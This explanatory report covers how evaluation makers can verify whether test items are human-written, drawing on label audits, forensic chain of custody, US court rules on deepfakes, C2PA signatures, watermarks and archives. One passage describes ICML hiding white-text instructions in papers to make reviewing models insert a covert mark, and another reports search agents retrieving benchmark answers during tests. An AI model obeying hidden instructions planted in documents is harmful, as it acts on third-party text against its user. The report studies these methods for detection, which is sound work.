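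Some synthetic items, such as generated questions in a collection of questions from real users, need to be removed rather than relabelled. The corrected score is then the estimated share of items that are both authentic and correctly answered, divided by the estimated share that are authentic.

One label audit works for every system tested on the set, because the evaluator only has to rescore each system on the same items. To compare two systems with similar scores, the evaluator can apply the method directly to the difference between their scores. Rare errors are harder to measure. If 400 audited items contain no wrong labels, the formula above gives a standard error of zero, but up to about 0.75% of all the labels could still be wrong.

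### What makes a label trusted

All of this depends on the trusted labels being right. Suppose the auditors in the first example had only reread the items, and had noticed all four labels that wrongly denied the system credit but only four of the 16 that wrongly gave it credit. The changes would have cancelled out, leaving a corrected score of 0.90 with a standard error of 0.007. The resulting range, about 0.886 to 0.914, would have been narrow but would have excluded the true score of 0.87.

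To verify an origin label, auditors need source records, such as drafts or a camera's original file, and some assurance that nobody has altered them. To verify an answer label, they need an independent derivation, such as a physicist solving the problem without seeing the existing answer or consulting a model, or a laboratory repeating the measurement. A second model's agreement is not independent evidence, for the reasons Kohli found. Kohli chose an older test of chatbot replies over its successor because the newer one takes some of its correct answers from the consensus of GPT-4o and Claude.

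Some audited items will have no surviving records. Leaving them out is risky because someone who pasted in a chatbot's answer has no drafts to show, so items without records may be synthetic more often than the rest. If 20 of the 400 items cannot be verified and each has two possible answers, the best and worst possible scores differ by five percentage points, which is more than the full width of the 95% range from sampling error.

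## Chain-of-custody rules from digital forensics and the courts

An auditor who checks a label against a contributor's drafts or a camera's original file needs to know that nobody has edited or swapped those files. Police laboratories and courts have the same problem with files from phones and computers, and they handle it by keeping a chain of custody, an unbroken record of who held an item, when, and what they did with it. This record is good for detecting changes made after collection, but it can't show that an item was already fake when someone handed it over.

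### What forensic practice requires

ISO/IEC 27037, an international standard from 2012, divides the early handling of digital evidence into four processes. Identification means finding and documenting the devices and files that may matter. Collection means taking a device, such as a phone, to a controlled place. Acquisition means copying the data and recording the method. Preservation means protecting the device and the copies from change or damage. If investigators can't remove a device, such as a hospital server that has to keep running, they may skip collection and copy the data on site.

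The standard also requires a custody record that gives each item a unique identifier and shows who had access to it, when and where, and why they took it out of storage. If a handler cannot avoid changing the item, the record includes the handler's name and the reason for the change. Another examiner who uses the same method and tools should get the same result.

Two American bodies give more practical detail. The Scientific Working Group on Digital Evidence (SWGDE), made up of forensic practitioners and researchers, publishes best-practice documents on copying data and checking hashes. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tests forensic tools, sets the federal standards for hash functions, and in 2022 published guidance on preserving digital evidence.

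Suppose police seize a computer that contains a video. The procedure is roughly as follows.

1. An examiner gives the computer's hard drive an identifier and records its serial number, its condition and the time.
2. The examiner connects the drive through a write blocker, which lets the laboratory's computer read the drive but not change it, and copies everything on it.
3. Software computes a hash of the drive's contents and another of the copy. If they match, the examiner logs the hash, the time and the software version.
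4. The examiner locks away the drive and a master copy, and makes a working copy for analysis.
5. Whenever the drive or a copy changes hands, both people sign the log.
6. An analyst recomputes the working copy's hash before using it, and again before trial, and compares it with the log.

A hash is a short fingerprint computed from a file. SHA-256, a common hash function, produces a hash of 64 characters. The hash begins 2cf24dba for a file containing only the word "hello" and 185f8db3 for one containing only "Hello". If two files have the same SHA-256 hash, the chance that they differ is negligible.

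The older functions MD5 and SHA-1 are weaker because researchers have constructed pairs of different files with the same hash. SWGDE still accepts both for checking that evidence has not changed, since nobody knows a practical way to create a file that matches the hash of an existing one. NIST wants SHA-1 out of use by the end of 2030. An evaluation maker should use SHA-256, because a dishonest contributor could prepare two files with the same MD5 or SHA-1 hash, submit one and later produce the other.

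The logged hash also needs protection, because anyone who can replace both a file and its log entry can make them match again. The people handling the files therefore shouldn't be able to edit the log.

### An evaluation item from contributor to test set

The same steps work for an essay that someone writes for an evaluation set. An invented log might look like this, with only the start of each hash shown.

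| Time | Who | What happened | Hash |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 March, 10:02 | Contributor 114 | Submitted an essay through the collection form | |
| 3 March, 10:02 | Collection server | Stored the original as read-only and computed its hash | 91c04e7a |
| 5 March, 14:30 | Editor A | Took a working copy and checked it | 91c04e7a |
| 5 March, 14:41 | Editor A | Ran a cleaning script that removed the writer's name and extra line breaks | 5fd2b836 |
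| 9 March, 09:15 | Reviewer B | Received the cleaned copy, checked it and confirmed the topic | 5fd2b836 |
| 20 March, 16:00 | Release manager | Checked the copy and added it to the test set as item 381, "human-written" | 5fd2b836 |

The cleaning script changed the file and therefore its hash, so the log has to connect the two versions. An auditor can run the same script on the original and check that the result has the second hash. If Editor A had made the changes by hand, an auditor couldn't make this check, and the log would need an explanation of each edit.

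When the set is complete, its makers can list every item's hash in one file and publish the hash of that list. Anyone who downloads the set later can check that nobody has changed, added or removed an item.

A log like this would have recorded which source text each altered version in DetectRL came from. A short program could then have found every misfiled text before release.

### What an intact chain cannot show

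If Contributor 114 copied the essay from a chatbot at 9:55, the label "human-written" is false, even though every log entry is true and every hash matches. The chain shows that item 381 is the essay that arrived at 10:02, apart from the logged cleaning, but it doesn't record what happened before then.

Recordings have the same weakness. Lars Daniel, a digital forensics expert, gives an example in an article reproduced in the papers of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (May 2026), which proposes changes to US federal evidence rules. Someone can display an AI-generated image on a monitor and photograph it with a phone. The new photograph records the actual time and place it was taken and has an unbroken history. An experienced examiner can often, but not always, find traces of the trick.

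Daniel recommends examining the whole device instead of the single file. An ordinary phone holds thousands of photographs with consistent file names, timestamps and location data, and the operating system records which application created each one. If a screenshot of a threatening message has no matching entry in the phone's message database, someone probably fabricated it. Daniel considers this the only consistently reliable method when authenticity is seriously in dispute. He does such examinations for a living, but his reasoning is sound, because a forger has to falsify many separate records and keep them consistent.

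An evaluation maker rarely gets to examine a contributor's computer. For an essay, the nearest equivalent is a record of how it was written, such as the document's editing history or the keystrokes typed into a form. A camera that cryptographically signs each photograph at capture starts the chain of custody earlier, though it would also sign a photograph of an AI-generated image on a monitor.

### How US courts test authenticity

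Federal Rule of Evidence 901 sets a low threshold for authentication. The party offering an item needs only enough evidence "to support a finding" that the item is what the party claims. For a recording, the judge decides only whether a jury could reasonably find it authentic. In *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules*, Furman (2026), the federal judge who chairs the committee, contrasts this with the standard for most other questions of admissibility, which requires the judge to find a fact more likely than not.

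One witness's testimony is often enough to meet the lower standard. In *Burnley v. Valentin*, a 2026 dispute over a settlement, the defendant said that a recorded phone call was a deepfake, a realistic fake made with AI. The court accepted the recording because someone who knew the defendant's voice recognised it. Daniel Capra, the law professor who drafts the committee's proposals, objects that a cloned voice can fool this kind of witness.

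Rule 902 lets some evidence in without a witness, and since 2017 two of its provisions have covered digital records. A qualified person can certify that an electronic system, such as one that logs when a door opens, produces accurate records (Rule 902(13)), or that data copied from a device or file matches the original, usually because the hashes match (Rule 902(14)). A certified hash has the same limit as a custody log, because a defendant can still dispute who put the data on the drive, according to the official note to Rule 902(14).

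Courts can admit a recording with almost no custody record. *Claiming deepfake was not enough to get video evidence suppressed* (Brown, 2026) describes *State v. Amyda*, in which police never found the device that had recorded a sexual assault and could not establish the video's digital history. The victim identified her bedroom, her clothing and a tattoo on the defendant's hand. The Iowa Supreme Court held that her identification was enough to admit the video, and that general publicity about deepfakes did not cast doubt on it.

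New York's highest court reached the opposite result in February 2026 in *Matter of M.S.*, a family court case about child abuse. It ruled 4–3 that the videos offered as evidence had not met the authentication requirement. The videos showed furniture that was in the actual room, but the majority pointed out that most fabricated videos borrow real details. It also noted that someone who had held the videos had technical skills. The dissenting judges objected that a party could now block any video by calling it a deepfake, without evidence.

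The New York majority was right that matching details are poor proof that a video is real if a forger could have copied them. But the dissenters raised a fair concern about the burden of requiring proof for every recording.

### The draft rule on AI fabrication

The committee has been working on deepfakes since 2023. Its draft of a new Rule 901(c), which it has not approved, uses a two-step test that is meant to avoid both problems.

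1. The party challenging an item has to present enough evidence for a reasonable person to find that generative AI fabricated all or part of it. Merely calling it a deepfake doesn't count.
2. If the challenger succeeds, the proponent has to persuade the judge that the item is more likely than not authentic. Otherwise the jury never sees it.

Suppose a landlord offers a voicemail in which a tenant admits causing damage. If the tenant says it is fake but offers no evidence, the ordinary low threshold applies. If the tenant's phone records show no call that day, the judge would probably move to the second step, where the landlord must meet a higher standard. According to the draft's explanatory note, a witness with knowledge, such as a friend who recognises the tenant's voice, will not ordinarily meet that standard because the witness may also have been fooled. The landlord might instead produce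 the original file from the voicemail provider.

The draft requires the challenger to give reasonable notice before trial, unless the court decides otherwise. It also applies to evidence under Rule 902, so a certificate would not protect an item from a well-supported challenge.

A good fake may give the challenger nothing to point to in the recording. *Proof Is Becoming a Subscription* (Brinsa, 2026), a commentary on the committee's October papers, reports that Capra has proposed adding a list of eight warning signs to the note. The last column below adds a plausible equivalent for an evaluation essay labelled "human-written".

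| Warning sign in Capra's list | Where it appears | Equivalent for an essay |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Missing or anomalous metadata | File records | A document with no recorded editing time |
| Inconsistent timestamps | File records | A submission time earlier than the task's release |
| Unexplained edits or compression artefacts | The item | An abrupt change of style halfway through |
| A derivative offered without the native file | File records | Pasted text with no original document |
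| Gaps in custody that allow tampering | Custody log | A week in which nobody recorded who had the file |
| Audio or synchronisation glitches | The item | A leftover chatbot phrase |
| The proponent's known use of generative AI tools | Context | A contributor who pasted chatbot answers in an earlier task |
| Independent evidence that contradicts the item | Context | A first-hand account of an event the writer did not attend |

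Six of the eight signs concern records or context rather than what someone can see or hear. *Mendones v. Cushman & Wakefield*, a California housing case, shows why records and context can help. The judge noticed that a supposed witness in a video had a monotone voice and mouth movements that didn't match her words. The metadata of one fake video also listed an iPhone 6 as the camera, although the plaintiffs' account required features that only an iPhone 15 or later has. The judge dismissed the case as a penalty. She remained suspicious of other exhibits but said the court lacked the time, money and expertise to analyse them.

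None of the signs is conclusive. Messaging apps often strip metadata from authentic photographs, and people delete originals for innocent reasons. A careful forger can create consistent timestamps. The challenger may also be unable to get the records, because the other side or a technology company holds them.

Opponents of the draft argue that courts can manage without it. The Iowa courts, for example, rejected an unsupported deepfake claim under existing rules. The law professor Edward Cheng expects that once fakes are common, juries will stop trusting videos on their own and will judge them by the witnesses who present them. Capra replies that fakes could mislead many juries before then, and that a general loss of trust would affect authentic and fake videos equally. He also argues that the existing threshold is too low when a challenger has real evidence of fabrication, which the challenger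 in the Iowa case did not have.

### How often courts face the problem

In January 2026 the Federal Judicial Center, the research agency of the US federal courts, surveyed federal trial and bankruptcy judges about deepfakes. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules published the results. Of the judges asked, 931 (45%) responded. Fifteen of them said that a litigant had challenged a photograph, video or recording as a deepfake, and ten of those 15 had seen this only once.

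These numbers don't measure how many fakes reach court, because some challenges are probably false and nobody challenges a fake that everyone believes. The researchers could trace only four of the reported disputes. One involved an expert report that arrived too late for the court to consider, and another concerned a zoomed-in clip of footage already in evidence. The court's records for a third showed no sign of a dispute.

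The fourth, from Texas, was much more serious. An informant had given the government false audiovisual evidence, which led a grand jury to indict an innocent person. Prosecutors later had the case dismissed without explaining why in the court record. The details came out in open court only in January 2026, when a judge sentenced the informant for obstruction of justice. Brinsa stresses that nobody has established whether generative AI produced the evidence. The case still shows that convincing false evidence can cause harm without a court ruling on its authenticity.

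Of the judges who had not faced a deepfake challenge and answered the question, 82% said they would require some initial showing from the challenger. Of those who described the showing, 35% would require only an argument that gave a reason for suspicion. New rules on deepfakes had the support of 55% of the judges without experience and five of the 15 who had faced a challenge, but 15 judges are too few to show that experience reduces support for new rules.

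In May the committee postponed its decision, and on 15 October it heard from a panel of experts in Boston that included academics, a NIST specialist and a forensic examiner. Brinsa reports that another panellist, Shira Anderson, a policy lawyer at OpenAI, did not expect any future scientific method to detect AI images. Devin Norder, a product director at Meta, told the committee that people can't distinguish the output of recent models from authentic media. Both work on labelling or tracing AI content, so they know the subject well but also have a professional interest in alternatives to detection. Anderson's view is a prediction, and some detectors still find evidence that people miss, as the experiments with forged scientific images showed.

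LCJ, a group that represents corporate defendants and their lawyers, says in its submission *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee* that the wider purpose of the October event was to ask whether the proposed AI rules are necessary. UIC Law Library's *A Deepfake Evidentiary Rule (Just in Case)* recounts that the committee had already decided in 2025 not to seek public comment on the deepfake rule, but to keep it ready in case problems arose. Officials now seem less likely to adopt it soon. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes them as "inching toward mothballing" the AI project. The rule could not have taken effect before December 2028 even if the committee had sought comment on it in May 2026.

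Canada has issued guidance instead of a new rule. Lee (2026), in *What the Canadian Judicial Council Says About AI and Deepfake Evidence*, explains that the council's guidance is not binding and relies on existing tools, such as authentication, chain of custody and cross-examination. The council warns judges about fakes presented as genuine and about genuine evidence dismissed as fake, often called the liar's dividend. It advises them to consider a deepfake claim with the rest of the evidence, neither accepting it just because the technology exists nor ignoring it. In *R. v. Medow*, an Ontario case cited in the guidance, the court agreed that deepfakes were improving but rejected unsupported claims that someone had manipulated police body-camera footage.

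### Which rules suit an evaluation

Most of the handling rules apply directly to test items. An evaluation maker can keep untouched originals, log every transfer and change, and check hashes before release. The person who runs the collection can sign a statement describing how the system records submissions, much like a certificate under Rule 902(13). Thomson Reuters describes short guides, called bench cards, that its research institute and the National Center for State Courts wrote to help judges question suspect evidence. Judges using them ask where an item came from, who had access to it, whether anyone altered it and what other evidence supports it. An evaluation maker can ask contributors the same questions while they still have their drafts.

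The courts' method of deciding authenticity would work poorly for evaluations because it depends on an opposing party. A defendant facing prison has a strong reason to question a video, and a lawyer to help. Nobody has a comparable reason to question an essay in an evaluation set, since the contributor wants payment and the evaluation maker wants a large set. If the draft rule's first step applied to evaluations, almost every item would enter the set unchallenged.

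Developers whose systems take the test have a reason to complain only about labels that lower their scores. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 two-answer items have wrong labels, and that a system loses credit on 25 of them and gains undeserved credit on the other 25, so the errors cancel out. If the developer reports only the 25 that lowered its score, correcting them raises the score 2.5 percentage points above its true value. A random audit avoids this bias, and the auditor can fill the role of an opposing party in court by questioning items whether or not anyone has complained.

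Evaluations should also use a different burden of proof from courts. Requiring proof for every recording might keep a victim's only evidence out of court, as the New York dissenters feared. Leaving an essay out of an evaluation does much less harm. A reasonable default is therefore to withhold the label "human-written" from any item without records of its origin. This may make the set less representative, because people who keep good records may write differently from others, so the evaluation maker should report how many items the rule removed.

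Even the higher standard in the draft rule is too low for an evaluation. A court decides about one recording at a time, but a score combines many labels. If every item were 51% likely to be authentic, each would pass the "more likely than not" test, and about 49% of the set would be synthetic. If each of 1,000 items were 95% likely to be authentic, about 50 would still be synthetic. In the earlier comparison of two detectors, that much contamination gave the better detector the higher measured false-alarm rate.

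Courts can also punish people who lie to them. The plaintiffs in *Mendones* lost their whole case, and the Texas informant pleaded guilty to a crime. A crowd worker who falsely promises not to use a chatbot risks losing a small payment and perhaps an account, so the promise is weaker evidence than sworn testimony. In the summarising experiment on Prolific, asking workers not to use a model had little effect by itself.

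A supervisor who watched a student write an essay has evidence about its origin that doesn't depend on how the essay reads. Someone who only reads the essay and says it sounds like a student could be fooled by a good imitation, as could the person who recognised the voice in *Burnley*. The supervisor may still work for the organisation (in court, the proponent) that wants to publish the set, so an outside auditor should hold a copy of the hashes and choose which items to check.

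## Signed files, watermarks and dated archives

A custody log usually begins when an item arrives, so it can't show whether a model made the item beforehand. Some evidence about its origin dates from before then and doesn't depend on how the item looks or reads. A camera can sign a photograph when taking it, a generator can leave a hidden mark in its output, and an archive can show that a text existed before any model could have written it.

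### How a camera signs a photograph

The best-known standard for signed files comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group that includes Adobe, Google and Microsoft. C2PA calls its records Content Credentials, or manifests. According to its *Use of Content Credentials to identify synthetic and non-synthetic content* (2026), a manifest contains assertions (statements about the file), a claim that ties them together, and a digital signature.

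Suppose a contributor photographs a street market for a set of real photographs, using a camera that supports the standard.

1. The camera computes a hash of the image and writes assertions, such as the time and the fact that it created the file.
2. It lists the assertions, including the one with the image's hash, in a claim.
3. It signs the claim with a private key, a secret number that only the signer should have.
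4. It embeds the manifest in the image file. Other tools may save it as a separate file.

Only someone with the private key can produce the signature, but anyone can check it with the matching public key. A certificate identifies the key's owner, as it does for a secure website. The evaluator's software recomputes the hash, checks the signature, and looks for the certificate's issuer on C2PA's trust list.

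C2PA's *Content Credentials Deployment Guidance* (2026) describes three possible results. "Valid" means the file and manifest are intact, but the signer may not be on the trust list. "Trusted" means the signer is on it. "No Content Credentials found" means the file never had a manifest or has lost it. An evaluator should insist on "trusted", because a forger can create a new key and sign a synthetic image with it.

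Even a trusted manifest can contain false statements. *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking* (2026) explains that a valid signature identifies the key that signed the metadata and shows that the metadata has not changed since, but does not certify that it is true. C2PA does not judge truth either, and it attributes to the signer only the statements listed as "created assertions", not those listed as "gathered" ones. An evaluator who relies on a statement about a file's origin should check which list it is in.

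### What version 2.4 can record

Version 2.4 of the standard, from April 2026, covers common image, video and audio formats, PDFs and Office documents. C2PA had already extended manifests to plain text in version 2.3. The standard uses fixed terms for the source of an item or a change:

| Term in the manifest | Meaning |
| --- | --- |
| trainedAlgorithmicMedia | A model generated the material |
| compositeWithTrainedAlgorithmicMedia | A model added to, corrected or enhanced the material |
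| compositeSynthetic | The item combines several elements, at least one of them AI-generated |
| humanEdits | A person made the change |

The term "humanEdits" is easy to misread. In an example from C2PA, a person edits an AI-generated image. The manifest for the edit contains "humanEdits", and the label for AI generation belongs to the earlier version. A program that read only the latest label would classify the image as human-made, so an evaluator has to check the image's full history.

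A signed file's manifest can mark a rectangle in a photograph, a few seconds of a recording, or the paragraphs of a report that an AI assistant wrote. It can also name the model and describe how much a person supervised it. With a complete record, evaluators who disagree about what counts as "AI-written" could each apply their own rule. But a word processor can record only what happens inside it. If a writer reads three paragraphs from a chatbot on a phone and retypes them, the document's history may show ordinary human typing.

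C2PA's conformance programme opened in June 2025 and had approved only 54 products from 31 companies by 14 May 2026. Other products use the standard without this approval.

### How signed provenance has failed

Nikon added Content Credentials to its Z6 III camera on 27 August 2025, as a beta feature. Within days the photographer Adam Horshack found a way to bypass it. The camera could combine several raw images, including one from a camera without the feature, and sign the result (PetaPixel, *Nikon Z6 III’s C2PA Functionality Has a Significant Security Vulnerability*, 2025). He also used the camera to sign an AI-generated image.

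Nikon confirmed the fault on 4 September and suspended the service, according to an email to users quoted in PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone* (2025). It then announced that it would revoke every certificate it had issued, as Digital Camera World's *Nikon revokes all C2PA image authenticity certificates after major vulnerability exposed* reports. Revoking a certificate means declaring that it should no longer be trusted.

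Revocation works only if verification software checks for it. *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues, 2026) dates Nikon's revocation to November 2025. More than six months later, Adobe's checking tool still reported the signature on Horshack's AI image as valid. Another tool, Verifieddit, reported it as invalid, and neither tool mentioned the revocation. C2PA makes the check optional to protect privacy, and allows it only through an online query about the certificate. Golaszewski and colleagues argue that downloadable lists of revoked certificates would protect privacy better, but C2PA forbids them.

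The same team found that a signature may not cover the whole file. Google's Pixel 10 Pro leaves a photograph's location data outside the signed part so that people can remove it for privacy. The researchers inserted a false location, and an approved verification tool displayed it without a warning. If a benchmark tested whether models can identify where a photograph was taken, someone could change the recorded answer without invalidating the signature.

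Signed files can also become impossible to verify, even if they haven't changed. Golaszewski and colleagues found that an unchanged image from an Arizona government pilot passed verification in January 2025 but failed a year later. C2PA states that manifests remain checkable indefinitely, even after the signer's certificate expires, but this relies on trusted timestamps, which are optional. Without one, a signature may no longer be verifiable once its certificate expires. An evaluation maker should therefore check credentials when a file arrives and keep the result with the original file.

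Golaszewski and colleagues based their full analysis on version 2.2 and an early version of the conformance programme. Google has since adopted some of their suggestions in the Pixel 10 Pro, and C2PA has adopted some in version 2.3, but the team says version 2.4 fixes none of the remaining problems. They also object that the programme relies largely on companies' own reports and doesn't examine source code. C2PA calls approval an independent sign that a product follows the standard. The contradictory verdicts on the Nikon image are good evidence that approval isn't enough by itself.

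#### Missing credentials and photographs of screens

Removing a manifest is much easier than forging one. Taking a screenshot removes it, as does exporting the file through a program that discards metadata. A credential check then can't distinguish a synthetic image from a photograph taken with an ordinary camera, since neither has a manifest. An evaluation maker can also remove manifests by accident, for example by resizing every image before checking its credentials.

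C2PA's advice on missing credentials is not entirely consistent. Its deployment guidance recommends caution, while its general explainer warns against drawing conclusions from their absence alone. The explainer's warning is reasonable while few cameras sign their images, because missing credentials are then weak evidence that an image is synthetic. Suppose that 8% of a set's images are synthetic, and that 5% of the authentic images and none of the synthetic ones have trusted camera credentials. An image without credentials then has an 8.4% chance of being synthetic, hardly more than before the check. If half of the authentic images had credentials, the chance would rise to about 15%.

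Keeping only signed photographs would reduce contamination but over-represent people with new cameras. For the same reason, the signed photographs can't serve as the trusted subset for correcting a score.

Photographing an AI-generated image on a monitor, as in Daniel's example, also defeats a camera signature, but extra sensor data may help expose the trick. heise online's *Photo news* notes that C2PA cameras often record autofocus information about the depth of objects in the scene. A monitor is flat, so a street scene with almost no variation in depth would be suspicious. The same test would be useless for photographs of documents or paintings, which are also flat.

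### How to test for a watermark

A watermark is part of the content itself, so it can survive a screenshot that removes the manifest. In text, it can be a slight preference for certain words. For example, before choosing each word, a generator can use a secret key and the previous word to split its vocabulary at random into two halves, then favour one half. A person who doesn't know the key will use favoured words about half the time.

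To test a text, someone with the key counts the favoured words, g, among its n words. The test measures how far this count is above chance:

z = (g − n/2) / (√n / 2)

If 140 of 200 words are favoured, z is about 5.7, and a count that high would occur by chance in roughly one text in 130 million. If 14 of 20 words are favoured, the share is still 70%, but a count that high would occur by chance about 6% of the time. The test therefore needs a reasonably long text. It also works poorly if only a few wordings are possible.

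A tester can calculate a watermark's false-alarm rate from its random division of words, without the collection of known human texts that an ordinary detector requires. The calculation assumes that each word is independent evidence, so the tester should count a repeated phrase only once.

The threshold also has to account for the number of items tested. If an evaluator tests 10,000 authentic essays and flags any result that chance would produce once in a thousand, about ten will be false alarms. A threshold of one in a million keeps the probability of any false alarm to at most 1%.

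#### Watermarks that a conference can add itself

Normally, a generator's provider has to add the watermark. *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* (Saha, Juneja and colleagues, 2026) describes how the machine-learning conference ICML got around this in 2026. The conference added white text, which people couldn't see but a model could read, to the papers it sent to reviewers. The text instructed the model to include a covert mark in any review it wrote.

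Suppose the conference chooses a phrase for each paper at random from a million possibilities. If a reviewer who never saw the hidden text happens to use one of these phrases, there is a one-in-a-million chance that it is the one chosen for that paper. ICML's actual method limits the chance of making any false accusation across the whole conference. This is valuable because large conferences have so many reviews. NeurIPS had more than 75,000 in 2025, so a method that wrongly flagged only 0.1% of honest reviews would produce roughly 75 false accusations.

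An evaluation maker could put a similar instruction in a task for crowd workers. A match would be strong evidence that a model had processed the task, though it wouldn't show how much of the answer the model wrote. The method would miss workers who typed the question into a chatbot by hand, and models that didn't follow the instruction.

#### What a missing watermark means

A negative result is much weaker evidence, because many generators leave no mark, and people who run a model on their own computers can usually decide whether it adds one. Contributors who know which generators add watermarks can also choose others. In the earlier example, 80 of 1,000 supposedly authentic items were synthetic. If half of the 80 came from generators that add a watermark, and the test detects 90% of those, the evaluator can remove 36. That leaves 44 synthetic items among 964, so the contamination rate falls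 from 8% to 4.6%. If only a tenth of the 80 came from such generators, the rate falls to 7.3%.

C2PA acknowledges that later changes can sometimes remove a watermark, and that people can sometimes forge one. A forged watermark could make an authentic item look synthetic. Watermarks also don't always indicate AI. Under C2PA's scheme, a watermark can link to an online manifest for a real photograph. An evaluator has to know what a watermark means before using it to change a label.

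Fingerprinting is another way to recover a lost manifest. A service computes a number from the image or sound itself, stores it with the manifest, and later looks for a match, as a music app does when it recognises a song from a short sample. The method leaves the content unchanged, but matches are approximate, and the service can find only files that somebody has registered.

### Proving that an item is old

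RAID, a large benchmark for detectors, followed the common practice of selecting human texts by date and used texts from before 2022. Saha and colleagues were stricter and wanted only peer reviews from before 2020, the year OpenAI released GPT-3. The 3,499 human reviews they used date from 2017 or earlier. They used reviews from NeurIPS 2013–2015 to set the thresholds for three open-source detectors, choosing values at which the detectors flagged none of these reviews.

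The right cutoff date depends on when a machine could first have produced that kind of item convincingly. Free online translation programs were popular long before 2020, so a translation from 2015 isn't necessarily a person's work. News agencies were publishing software-written reports on company earnings by the mid-2010s.

The item's age also needs evidence. A date printed on a web page is weak evidence, because the owner can rewrite the text and leave the date unchanged. File dates are just as easy to alter. Stronger evidence comes from someone other than the item's supplier, and it usually shows the latest date the item could have been made.

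**Archive captures.** The Internet Archive and Common Crawl record when they saved each copy of a page. If a 2018 capture contains an essay, the essay existed by then. The evaluator has to compare the essay's text with the captured copy, since an old capture of the same address may contain different text. Putting the archived copy in the evaluation set is safest. The evidence depends on the archive's clock being correct and on nobody having altered its files, so matching captures from two independent archives are stronger evidence than a capture from one.

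**Trusted timestamps.** RFC 3161, an internet standard from 2001, describes how to date a file without showing it to anyone.

1. The owner computes the file's hash and sends only the hash to a time-stamping authority.
2. The authority adds the current time, signs the hash and time together, and returns the result.
3. Anyone who later receives the file can recompute its hash and check it against the signed record.

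A **public log** is a list that its operator can add to but should never rewrite. In a common design, software hashes the entries in pairs, then hashes those results in pairs, and so on until one hash represents the whole list. Changing any earlier entry would change this final hash. If outsiders keep copies of it, the operator can't secretly insert a backdated entry, so a log requires less trust in one organisation than a timestamp does. Showing that a particular entry belongs to a list of a million takes only about 20 hashes, because each round of pairing halves the number that remain.

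None of these methods establishes the earliest date a text could have been written. Anyone can timestamp a Shakespeare sonnet today, and a timestamp from this morning doesn't show whether a person or a model wrote an essay last night. Few people timestamped their essays in 2018, so the evidence that a text is old usually comes from archives.

Timestamps are more useful for protecting records of new items. An evaluation maker can timestamp a hash of the complete test set before testing any system, to prove later that nobody changed the labels to suit the results. The hash should cover the whole set and a long random string. If it covered only one short label, such as "unsafe", an outsider could hash the likely answers and see which matched.

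Golaszewski and colleagues found that someone can replace the timestamp on a C2PA-signed file without detection, because the timestamp covers the file's signature but nothing in the signed data refers back to the timestamp. An honest timestamp authority stamps only the current time, so replacing the original with a new stamp from that authority would make the file look newer than it is. The new stamp would still correctly show that the file existed by that date, but it would be poor evidence of when someone took a photograph. Making a file look older would require a false date that the verification software accepted, for instance from a dishonest authority.

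### What old material costs

Old items can be a poor substitute for current ones. In Saha and colleagues' tests, thresholds based on the 2013–2015 reviews had false-alarm rates between 0% and 0.2% on other human reviews. But all the human reviews were from 2017 or earlier. The thresholds remained usable for a few years before chatbots became common, but the result doesn't show that they would work on reviews from 2026.

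Detection can also look easier than it is when the human and synthetic texts date from different years. If the human essays are from 2015 and the synthetic ones discuss events in 2026, a detector can score well by recognising the year. Saha and colleagues reduced this problem by having models review the same papers as the human reviewers. This controls for subject, but a modern model may still use expressions that nobody used in 2015.

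Old public texts have also had years to leak into training data. Saha and colleagues acknowledge that commercial detectors may have trained on the same human reviews, which could make their false-alarm rates look too low. Leakage can also make those rates look too high, because some detectors treat text as synthetic if a language model can easily predict it, and a model may easily predict a human text that it has memorised.

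Systems that can search the web can find a test's answers while taking it, even if they have never seen the test before. In *Search-Time Data Contamination*, Han, Mankikar and colleagues (2025) studied search agents, which look up information online before answering, on the benchmarks Humanity's Last Exam, SimpleQA and GPQA. For about 3% of the questions, the agents found the dataset with its answers on Hugging Face, a site that hosts such datasets. After the researchers blocked the site, accuracy on those questions fell by about 15%.

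If that means 15 percentage points, the effect on a whole benchmark's score would be just under half a point. That is small, but it could matter between systems with nearly equal scores. These benchmarks were all released in 2023 or later, so even a recent set can leak. The 3% counts only cases in which an agent found the dataset during the test, not questions that were in the models' training data. Han and colleagues found signs that Hugging Face was not the only source of answers.

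Collecting new text from the web avoids some of these problems but makes the text's origin uncertain again. Allaham and Diakopoulos (*Synthetic Sources?*, 2026) put 712 questions about politics, health and the environment to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. The detector Pangram classified about 16% of the distinct sources these four systems cited as AI-generated. That figure includes the detector's errors, but it is a good reason not to assume that pages found through an AI search engine are human-written.

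Old material that nobody has published can avoid both leakage and contamination. A school might have handwritten exam scripts from 2014 in storage. An evaluation maker would need permission to use them and a reliable record of where they had been kept since. The scripts would stay useful only while the test remained private. Even then, they would only show how students wrote in 2014.

### What each kind of evidence proves

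| Evidence | What it proves | What its absence means | Who must be trusted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Trusted camera signature | The signed part of the file is unchanged since a recognised key signed it | Very little while few cameras sign, because manifests are also easy to remove | The camera maker, the certificate issuer and the verification software |
| Manifest that declares AI generation | A signer declared that a model generated or changed the content | Very little, because many tools add no manifest and people can remove one | The signer and the verification software |
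| Generator's watermark | The content very probably includes that generator's output, unless someone forged the mark | Only that the test found no output from generators it covers | The holder of the key and whoever runs the test |
| Mark requested by a hidden instruction | A model very probably processed the task | A person may have answered, or the model may have missed or ignored the instruction | Whoever chose the mark and kept it secret |
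| Archive capture | The captured content existed by the recorded date | Nothing about origin, because archives miss many pages | The archive |
| RFC 3161 timestamp | A file with this hash existed by the stated time | Nothing about origin, because most files have no timestamp | The time-stamping authority |
| Public log entry | A file with this hash existed by the time the log published the entry | Nothing about origin, because most files are in no log | Outsiders who keep copies of the log's earlier hashes |

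## Recording origin in dataset documentation

A camera signature, an archive capture or a typing record helps later users of an evaluation dataset only if the dataset's makers record which items it covers. The natural place to do this is the dataset's documentation, but most standard documentation forms describe the dataset as a whole, and several predate chatbots.

### What the forms cover

Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues (2018), in *Datasheets for Datasets*, proposed that every dataset come with a document like the datasheet for an electronic component. The dataset's creators answer questions about its purpose, contents, collection, processing and maintenance. The answers relevant to origin cover what kinds of people collected the data, when they collected it, and whether the material itself dates from that period. In a recent collection of old news articles, for example, the material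 is older. No question mentions generative models, and the closest one concerns values derived from other data, such as a model's guess at someone's age.
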